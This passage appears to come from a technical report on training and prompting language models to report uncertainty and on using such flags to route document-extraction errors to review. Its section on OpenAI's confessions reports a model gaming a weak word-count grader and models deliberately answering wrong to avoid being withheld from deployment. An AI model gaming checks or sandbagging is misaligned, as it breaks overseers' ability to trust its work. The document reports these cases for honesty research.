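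## Training and prompting models to use the channel

Ordinary training rarely compares a model's stated confidence with the accuracy of its answers. A developer can add that comparison to the training reward, or leave the model unchanged and state the penalties for errors and abstentions in the prompt.

### A confidence score and an "uncertain" marker

In April 2026, Guo and colleagues trained open Llama models with 8 billion parameters to report doubt, either with a confidence score after the answer or with the marker "uncertain" during the reasoning. They trained both versions with reinforcement learning on factual questions.

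A right answer given with confidence p scored 2p − p² and a wrong one scored −p², so a wrong answer lost 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. After training, accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average confidence fell from 87% to 40% and calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

The new scores still need checking before anyone sets a threshold. In a breakdown of 500 questions, the model gave about 60% confidence on 182 and got 38% of those right. It gave 70% or more on 62 and got 78% of those right. The paper also reports that only about 3% of wrong answers had confidence above 50%, but the figure in its breakdown is 35%.

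The marker had a different reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

These reward values set a threshold for using the marker. If p is the chance of a right answer, the average reward is 3.5p for a response with the marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) for one without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. A company that wanted a threshold of 75% could raise the reward for a right answer with a marker to about 4.3. Responses with more than two markers received a further penalty.

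In one example, the question was where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. The trained model named Alice Paul as the founder, then wrote the marker when it could not supply her birthplace. On 1,100 questions left out of training, its responses divided as follows:

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 499 | 154 | 653 |
| Right | 150 | 297 | 447 |
| Total | 649 | 451 | 1,100 |

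The marker flags wrong answers with a precision of 77% and a recall of 76%, up from about 15% before training. But a missing marker is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, because 34% of the unmarked answers were wrong.

Guo and colleagues report a higher recall of 88% for their full system, in which a probe on the model's activations decides whether a marker should trigger a search. This figure is hard to reconcile with the counts above, since 154 wrong answers had no marker to trigger a search.

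Average accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5% across six sets of questions, but most of this gain seems to come from formatting. The grading program looked for a final answer line, which the model wrote in only 58.9% of its responses before training. Of the responses that had one, about 30% were right before training and 29% after.

### Doubt as a trigger for a search

Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when to look something up. The model answered a question, searched once if it had signaled doubt, and answered again with the evidence. The results cover 2,500 questions:

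| | Right answers | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always search | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained model, confidence score | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Untrained model, marker | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained model, confidence score | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained model, marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

The trained models did far better than constant searching, and the one with the confidence score made about half as many searches. Better timing of searches can't explain the whole gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy was 29.2% without training or searching and 52.4% for the model with the trained confidence score, which searched for only 25% of the questions. If timing were the only difference, nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, yet searching for every question lowered accuracy to 25.4%. The trained model's first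 answers were probably also better, or better suited to the grading. The comparison doesn't include a trained model that never searched, which would have settled this.

### What each kind of training changes in the network

Confidence training changed the model's predictions almost only at the digits of the score. The similarities between different responses' activations at that point also stayed nearly the same in every layer. Before training, the model gave high scores to both right and wrong answers. Training moved many of the wrong answers toward low scores. It seems to have improved how the model turned an existing signal into a number.

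Marker training also changed the predictions for the words around the marker and moved the late-layer activations away from those of the original model. The weights had changed by similar amounts in both versions, so a larger update doesn't explain these broader effects. The marker seems to require an internal state that the original model did not have.

In both versions, the report depends on more than the place where it appears. Replacing the activations at the digits of the score had little effect. Replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect, which suggests that the model builds up its estimate as it works. Guo and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because each replacement changed a single token's state.

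### The Brier score as a reward

The reward for the confidence score is the same as one that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had written in another form:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The model's reward is y minus its Brier score.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 90%, it earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 when it is right and −0.9² = −0.81 when it is wrong. On average that is:

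0.7 × 0.99 − 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.45

If it states 70% instead, it earns 0.91 or −0.49, for an average of 0.49. Exaggerating costs 0.04 points. With p as the true chance of being right, the general formula is:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right, and p² grows as that probability rises. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

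The reward must include the point for being right. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while a model that honestly stated 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. With the point included, the deliberate error scores 0 and the honest answer averages 0.49. With some other penalties, such as a logarithmic one, a deliberate error could still score higher. A model that honestly states 50% would lose 0.69 on average under the logarithmic penalty, more than the half point it can expect for being right.

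Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
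|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model that rates answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its confidence scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Adding a Brier term to the reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the scores still ranked answers about as well as on HotpotQA, but the calibration error was seven times as high. A company that used such a model on a new kind of document could probably still use the scores to decide what to review first, but it would have to choose a new threshold.

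The reward mattered more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers left out the written analysis of uncertainty, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and responses were less than half as long. When they added the analysis to the model rewarded only for correct answers, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A similar run on mathematics problems was less successful. The Brier reward gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate rating model. A short round of supervised training beforehand closed that gap, but accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

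### When the reward has nothing to work with

In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times, and the update favors the responses that received higher rewards than the others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model can learn only from the confidence values it writes. If it writes 90% every time, it can't learn that 30% would have received a higher reward.

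*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to calibrate Qwen3-14B by training it with a Brier reward. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning, so the result doesn't rule out the method for that model. Supervised training from the same starting point reduced calibration error to 0.031.

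*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a milder version of this. After training with Damani's reward on mathematics, a model still gave mostly high confidence scores and almost never a very low one. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest calibration error on familiar kinds of problems, but not on new ones.

Guo and colleagues' starting model gave a confidence of 30% or less on about 7% of its wrong answers. These low scores may have been frequent enough for the reward to reinforce. Before paying for such training, a developer can sample a few hundred responses and check whether the model ever gives low scores.

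Supervised training avoids the problem by showing the model which score to write. It can also change the model's answers. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on confidence labels alone. Although the training included no examples of checking, the models began to write longer answers and check their work on questions where their confidence was low. Both calibration and accuracy improved on school mathematics and on two other sets of reasoning problems. However, Guo and colleagues tested two supervised methods that lowered accuracy from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%.

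### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Most companies rent their models and can change only the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prompt can do. They told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They also asked it for a confidence score and gave it five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model said "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see whether it was right to abstain.

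With these payoffs, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%. The prompt doesn't include that threshold, and its instruction to say "I don't know" if the model "truly" doesn't know could suggest a much lower one.

GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of PopQA's factual questions. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Even so, 35.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

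Zong and colleagues compare this prompt with two simpler methods. One just allows the model to answer "I don't know". The other asks for a confidence score, and ordinary code then accepts the highest-scoring answers, up to the number the model gave with the full prompt. On their main measure, which gives equal weight to catching errors and keeping right answers, the full prompt did best for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, while the confidence-score method did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini.

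The announced payoffs give a less favorable picture. This table shows the average points per question, calculated from the published rates:

| | "I don't know" allowed | Code applies a threshold | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A model that declined every question would have scored 0.40. None of the three models scored that high with the full prompt, so all of them still answered too often for the stakes they had been given. Llama scored 0.40 in the first column only because it declined 99.8% of the questions.

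Each part of the prompt did change GPT-5 mini's behavior:

| | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% |

GPT-5 mini responded to the payoffs without calculating from them. When the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, the right confidence threshold for answering rose from 70% to over 99%, but the model's abstentions still caught about 47% of its errors. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know", far more than a right answer could earn, it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it knew. It abstained more when the prompt made abstaining sound attractive, whatever the size of the penalty.

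Part of the reason may be that GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning in these tests. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation experiment, stated costs helped most when models could reason at length. Prompting also can't make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini with the full prompt answered 74% of the questions, and 87% of those answers were wrong.

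A prompt that states payoffs is easy to try and can make a model more cautious. But the payoffs don't predict how cautious it will become, so a developer has to measure how the model behaves at each setting.

### A separate report with its own reward

In the methods so far, the model expresses doubt as part of its answer. OpenAI's confessions are instead a second output, which has its own reward and which the model writes when prompted by a system message. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these confessions.

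If one score covered both the answer and the confession, admitting a fault could lower the score by drawing the grader's attention to it, so training would discourage confessions. With separate rewards, a model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

Training a model to confess honestly doesn't require a perfect grader. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task in which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Even if a false denial in the confession also fools the grader half the time, a true admission has a higher expected reward than the denial as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

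OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader's accuracy on the answers fell during training. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%.

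A confession contains a verdict on each objective and a field called "uncertainties and conflicts" for ambiguities, doubts and judgment calls. This field is the part of a confession most like an unsure channel. A model can describe a violation there while marking every objective as met, so software that reads only the verdicts would miss the violation.

Barak and colleagues had another model sort confessions into five groups: those that named the bad behavior as the reason for a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it. When the behavior had occurred, training made the model much more likely to name it under a failed objective instead of just saying it was unsure. Even before training, the model rarely confessed to bad behavior that had not occurred.

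One test had the opposite result. Some models gave wrong answers on purpose when the prompt included a statement that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. After training, they often admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

A model can report a deliberate shortcut, such as writing a false word count, more easily than confusion because the evidence of the shortcut is in its own response or reasoning. If it misread an instruction or remembered a wrong date, its record of the task looks the same as it would after a right answer. OpenAI's results concern broken instructions and don't measure whether entries in the uncertainties field predict factual errors.

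### Admissions that no one rewards

A study of what happens when the report is not rewarded supports the case for rewarding it directly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model first learned from examples that included admitting failure, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

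The researchers ran the same training 20 times with different random seeds. The share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even splitting the same calculations into different batches, which alters only the rounding of numbers, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%. In one test, ten runs that continued from the same model, saved halfway through training, ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

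When the researchers inserted a message saying that the attempt was wrong, the model did not admit the failure more consistently. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission did help, so part of the problem was getting the model to start its report.

Behavior became consistent across runs when training specified when it should occur. A polite phrase with no clear trigger appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a label in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, the model followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed problems, but this lowered the number of problems the small models solved. They did not test a separate reward for honesty.

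These results come mostly from small models solving puzzles, although a 32-billion-parameter model also varied widely over eight runs. A company that has measured its flag's recall should measure it again each time it retrains the model, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

All of this training assumes that a model can learn to tell when it is wrong. Yax and colleagues had the ten models predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

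Before training, the models' written statements of confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but that confidence estimate came from a probe on the models' activations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the concentration of the model's answers:

concentration = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

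Concentration is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. If a model gives 97% to option B and 1% to each of three others, its concentration is 0.88 whether or not B is right. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if B is right and at most 1% if B is wrong.

For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations on new topics were:

| | With accuracy | With concentration |
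|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test covered separate specialties. The same pattern held across the models. Those trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on arithmetic, but their predictions for science and medicine tracked concentration instead. The further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions tracked concentration rather than accuracy. The models also learned to predict concentration before they learned to predict accuracy.

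The trained model predicted high accuracy for many medical questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, so it may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. They tested small models that answered without reasoning, and working through a problem can expose mistakes that a quick answer would miss. But if a model has learned a wrong fact, reasoning may not reveal the error.

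Calibration training should therefore help most with errors where the model wavers between answers. It can also help with confident errors if similar ones appear in the training data. If a model has often misread faded receipts during training, it can learn to lower its confidence on them. On a new vendor's form, it will probably base its confidence on how strongly it favors its answer. If it misreads a digit on that form the same way every time, catching the error requires information from outside the model, such as a purchase order with the right total.

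## Using the flag in a product pipeline

Published results can't tell a company how well a flag will work on its own documents, so the company has to measure that itself. It can do so in six steps:

1. Label a random sample of the product's own traffic with the correct answers.
2. Measure the flag's precision and recall on that sample.
3. If the model gives a score, recalibrate it against the labels.
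4. Set the cut-off from the costs of a review and an error.
5. Once the product is in use, audit unflagged items at random.
6. Repeat the process after every change of model or prompt, because models have different thresholds and even a reworded request can shift their scores.

### Labeling a sample

The sample has to be random and include unflagged invoices to show how many errors the flag missed. Reviewers already see every flagged invoice, so their corrections are enough to measure the flag's precision.

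Suppose a company labels 500 random invoices, and its flag works as in the earlier example with 10,000 items. The company can expect to find about 50 errors, 20 of them flagged, and 20 false alarms. Recall would be 40% and precision 50%, each with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The sample is large enough to show that the flag beats random selection, which would have a precision of 10%, but too small to distinguish a recall of 40% from one of 50%.

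Wrong labels can make a good confidence score look bad, because a correct answer with high confidence looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. In their trivia test, Meyer and colleagues first graded answers by matching them to a list of accepted ones. This marked "Hazell" wrong because the list had "James Hazell". After they checked every apparent error by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

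Labels produced by a model still need checking. Meyer and colleagues had Claude compare claims from short biographies with Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. Reference labels may also cover less than the model was asked to find. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a study of extraction from reports on cyberattacks, attributes 19.9% of failures to gaps in the scope of the reference labels and only 1.2% to hallucination.

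### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration replaces each raw score with an estimate of how often answers with that score are right. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × raw score + b))

Software chooses a and b to fit the labeled answers as closely as possible. Isotonic scaling assumes no particular shape, only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Where the data break that rule, it merges neighboring scores and gives them their combined accuracy. In this invented example, the model gave each score to 100 answers:

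| Stated confidence | Right answers | After Platt scaling | After isotonic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70 | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 78 | 74% | 76% |
| 95% | 74 | 76% | 76% |

With a threshold of 75%, none of these answers would go to review based on their raw scores. After Platt scaling, answers with raw scores of 85% and 90% would go to review, and after isotonic scaling, only those with 85% would. Isotonic scaling fits the sample more closely, including its noise, so it needs more labels. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is safer for a small sample.

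Neither method makes a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) applied isotonic scaling to a confidence score for invoice fields. Calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926.

A company should therefore choose a signal by its AUROC and correct the calibration afterward. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answer questions that were mostly about a given passage. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of just 0.07, but it barely beat chance at separating right answers from wrong ones and took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. A score trained on the model's activations had a calibration error of 0.22 but an AUROC of about 0.88, so after recalibration it would be far more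 useful than the stated confidence.

Using the system on a new kind of document requires new labeled examples. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of document extraction, found that thresholds did not transfer to new datasets. With about 120 labeled fields from the new data, the system could adjust how it combined its signals. This raised AUROC for one of its two confidence scores from 0.641 to 0.905 in one case and from 0.675 to 0.829 in another. Simple recalibration could not have produced these gains because it uses only one score.

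The same caution applies to any score that users see. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers not to present a model's high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless they have validated it for that task and deployment.

### Setting the cut-off

Once a score is calibrated, the cost rule gives the threshold, which is 75% when an error costs four times as much as a review. Many products start from a default threshold instead. The insurance prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) filters out extractions that score below 0.7. If the score is calibrated, that threshold suits a task where an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review.

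The company should choose the threshold on one part of its labeled data and test it on another, because a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of labeling radiology reports, set its thresholds on 256 examples and tested them on 255 others. The system accepted 140 of the 255, which cut the estimated manual work from 510 minutes to 230. If no threshold meets the requirements, the company should neither automate the task nor relax the threshold after seeing the errors, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

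A score also allows more than two routes. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a financial tool that passes confident answers directly, sends uncertain ones to a junior analyst, and sends the least confident to a senior analyst. On benchmark data, the most confident 30% of answers were 95.3% accurate, the middle 11% were 72.9% accurate, and the rest were 12.1% accurate. At the invoice prices, acting on an answer from the middle group without review would cost $1.08 on average, so a $1 review would barely pay for itself.

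### What the flag saves

A yes-or-no flag leaves only the choice of whether to review the flagged items. In the example with 10,000 items, the model gets 1,000 wrong and flags 800, of which 400 are wrong. With a review cost of $1, an error cost of $4 and reviewers who catch every error, the options compare as follows:

| | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 1,000 | $4,000 |
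| Review the 800 flagged items | 800 | 600 | $3,200 |
| Review 800 items at random | 800 | 920 | $4,480 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

The flag saves $800 compared with no review. Reviewing the same number of items at random loses $480, so the saving comes entirely from which items the flag selects. A perfect flag would mark only the 1,000 errors and reduce the cost to $1,000.

The flag saves money here because its precision is above 1/4, which is the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. Recall doesn't affect whether the flag is worth using, but at a given precision it determines how much the flag saves.

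The same flag saves money only when an error costs between $2 and about $15. Half of the flagged items are wrong, so reviewing them is worthwhile if an error costs more than $2. Of the unflagged items, 6.5% are wrong, so if an error costs more than about $15, it is cheaper to review those as well.

### When fewer flags mean more missed errors

Suppose a model update cuts the number of flags to 300, of which 150 mark real errors, while the model still gets 1,000 items wrong:

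| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 800 | 300 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 40% | 15% |
| Residual error rate | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Total cost | $3,200 | $3,700 |

The 250 additional missed errors are all among items that nobody checks, so the company can find them only through an audit. The change can easily be mistaken for an improvement, because reviewers have less to do and half of the items they check are still wrong.

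Detecting the rise with random audits takes a large sample. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of audited items needed in each period is about:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Using the unrounded rates behind 6.5% and 8.8%, this gives about 2,200 items before the update and 2,200 after it. Auditing 2,200 items costs $2,200 and catches about 140 errors, worth roughly $570. The net cost is about $1,600, twice what the flag saves on 10,000 items. An audit of this size makes sense only for a company that has a much larger volume or can spread the audit over many months.

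A smaller audit is enough to check whether there are fewer flags because the model makes fewer errors. If recall were still 40%, the 150 flagged errors would imply 375 errors in total. The other 225 would be among the 9,700 unflagged items, for a residual error rate of 2.3%. An audit of 200 unflagged items would then find about five errors, compared with about 18 if the flag had become worse at catching errors.

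The company can also test the new model on its 500 labeled invoices before releasing it. The old flag caught 20 of the 50 errors in that sample. The new one would catch seven or eight, a large enough drop to notice.

### Other signals and their costs

A product can use signals other than the model's own report. Kumar, who works for a software vendor, compared several on invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted. About 27% of the fields were wrong:

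| Signal | AUROC | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | A few more words of output |
| Token confidence | 0.705 | Access to token probabilities |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.744 | Five times as many calls |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 | A second reading of the document, token probabilities and labeled fields |
| Classifier using checks against the scanned text | 0.896 | A second reading, text-recognition software and labeled fields |
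| Classifier using all the signals | 0.928 | All of these except the five repeated answers |

Kumar concludes that extraction errors come from the document more than from the model, because a classifier using checks against the scanned text beat one using token probabilities. But the difference was only 0.016 and the test set contained just 71 wrong fields, so it could be due to chance. Training seems to matter more than the choice of signal. A simple average of token probabilities scored 0.705, while a classifier that learned from 1,072 labeled fields how to combine several token statistics scored 0.880. A company that labels fields to test its flag can therefore also use those labels to build a better one.

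**Token confidence** costs almost nothing when the provider makes it available, but how well it detects errors depends heavily on which tokens are used. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, average token confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 when it covered only the answer field and 0.64 when it also covered the formatting and a longer explanation. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) used the lowest token probability in each field and reported an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97. On one of its two tasks, the first token's probability was close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.64. One doubtful digit can make a whole field wrong, and the average or first-token probability can easily miss it.

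**A trained score** needs labelled data but adds little computation to each answer. Alves and Vermeersch's score, which reads an open model's activations, accepted about 65% of answers at a cut-off of 0.5, and 95% of those were right. The roughly one third it flagged contained more than four fifths of the errors. For models whose activations aren't available, the researchers trained classifiers on the passage, question and answer alone. These had an AUROC of about 0.80, the same as token confidence. Nearly all of the data came from a single set of questions, and the activation-based score transferred only modestly to other question sets.

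**A second model** adds at least one more call per document. The document system in *MADP* (2026) can have several models read the same page and send any disagreement to a person. The second model can instead check the first one's answer, but this can produce many false alarms when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models detect fabricated citations. If 2% of citations were fabricated, the share of flags that were correct would be about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and 4% for GPT-5.1. If each review cost $1, reviewing Gemini's flags would save money only if a missed fabrication cost more than $6.25. For GPT-5.1, it would have to cost more than $25.

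**Rule-based checks** take little compute, but someone has to write and maintain them. Software can test whether the line items add up to the total, whether the vendor is in the company's records, and whether the extracted value appears anywhere in the document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that sends a document to a person if its key fields can't be traced to its text, regardless of the model's confidence rating. Such a check can miss errors such as returning the due date as the invoice date, because the due date does appear in the document.

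### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question several times reveals uncertainty only if its answers differ. Suppose a model reads an unclear total as $350 in 60% of attempts and as $850 in the other 40%. The chance that five attempts all agree is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, so a rule that flags any disagreement would flag this total 91% of the time. If the model instead misreads the total as $850 in 95% of attempts, all five attempts will give that wrong answer 77% of the time. If it makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question won't reveal the error.

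Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine original errors in all three new answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight. Agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below that of the models' stated confidence on the same questions. On Kumar's invoices, agreement did slightly better than stated confidence. The two tests suggest that the better signal depends on the task.

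*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer's informal test of four models, reports better results for repetition. In each of two runs, each model calculated the total playing time in a season for eight sports leagues, five times per league. The stability of the models' answers tracked their accuracy, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but their stated confidence did not.

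Accuracy and stability are related partly because of how they are measured. When four of five answers are right and the fifth is far off, that one answer lowers both the average accuracy and the stability. The exceptions are more informative. For some little-known leagues, a model guessed too high a number of games every time, so its answers were stable but wrong.

Catching a consistent error takes information that doesn't come from the same reading of the document. If the line items are $120 and $230, a total of $850 fails an addition check even if the model gives it every time. A second model can also help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

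### How people respond to "I'm not sure"

Many products show doubt to the user instead of a paid reviewer. An early experiment found that this can help. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I’m Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. The AI was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, which the researchers placed at random:

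| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect, making people less likely to accept wrong answers. People still did best without the AI, which is unsurprising because it was wrong half the time.

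The AI's high error rate also made hedging look more helpful than it would be in most products. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, hedges placed at random would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 26% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time, as in the invoice example, they would lower accuracy. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, so the 26% threshold is approximate.

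A numerical uncertainty score may have less effect than a hedge. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o mini. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or answered correctly. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0% without improving accuracy.

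When people saw a score for each step of the reasoning, they clicked on a source in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any scores, and searched the web less often. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, so better scores might have helped more.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested the quality of the hedges directly. The study showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces according to someone's instructions, and asked whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right:

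| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Hedges helped when the researchers, who knew the right answers, placed them only on wrong moves, but a product can't do this. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them were on wrong moves, hardly more than the 64% expected by chance. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged by mistake and 87% of those that were not hedged. The overall difference between hedges based on the model's uncertainty and no hedges was not statistically significant.

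The piece descriptions led people to accept fewer wrong moves, even though they showed no measure of the AI's uncertainty, because people could compare what the AI had done with the instructions. For an invoice, the equivalent is to show the relevant part of the scan beside the extracted value.

Hedges in everyday chats seem to have little effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. The odds that a user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than simply going on, were 1.10 times as high when the answer contained uncertain wording as when it didn't. The wording may not have caused this difference, and the records don't include any checks that people made outside the chat.

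These results matter for the cost example, which assumes that reviewers catch every error. When the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong and did not hedge, people who saw its answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI answers. Trained reviewers with the document in front of them should do better, but if they caught only half of the flagged errors, the company would pay $4,000 ($800 for reviews and $3,200 for the 800 remaining errors), the same as with no review.

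A company can measure this by mixing known errors into the review queue. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends reporting how often reviewers accept a wrong value and how often they change a correct one. Labelers would be less influenced by the model's answer if they entered their own value before seeing it.

### Figures from deployed systems

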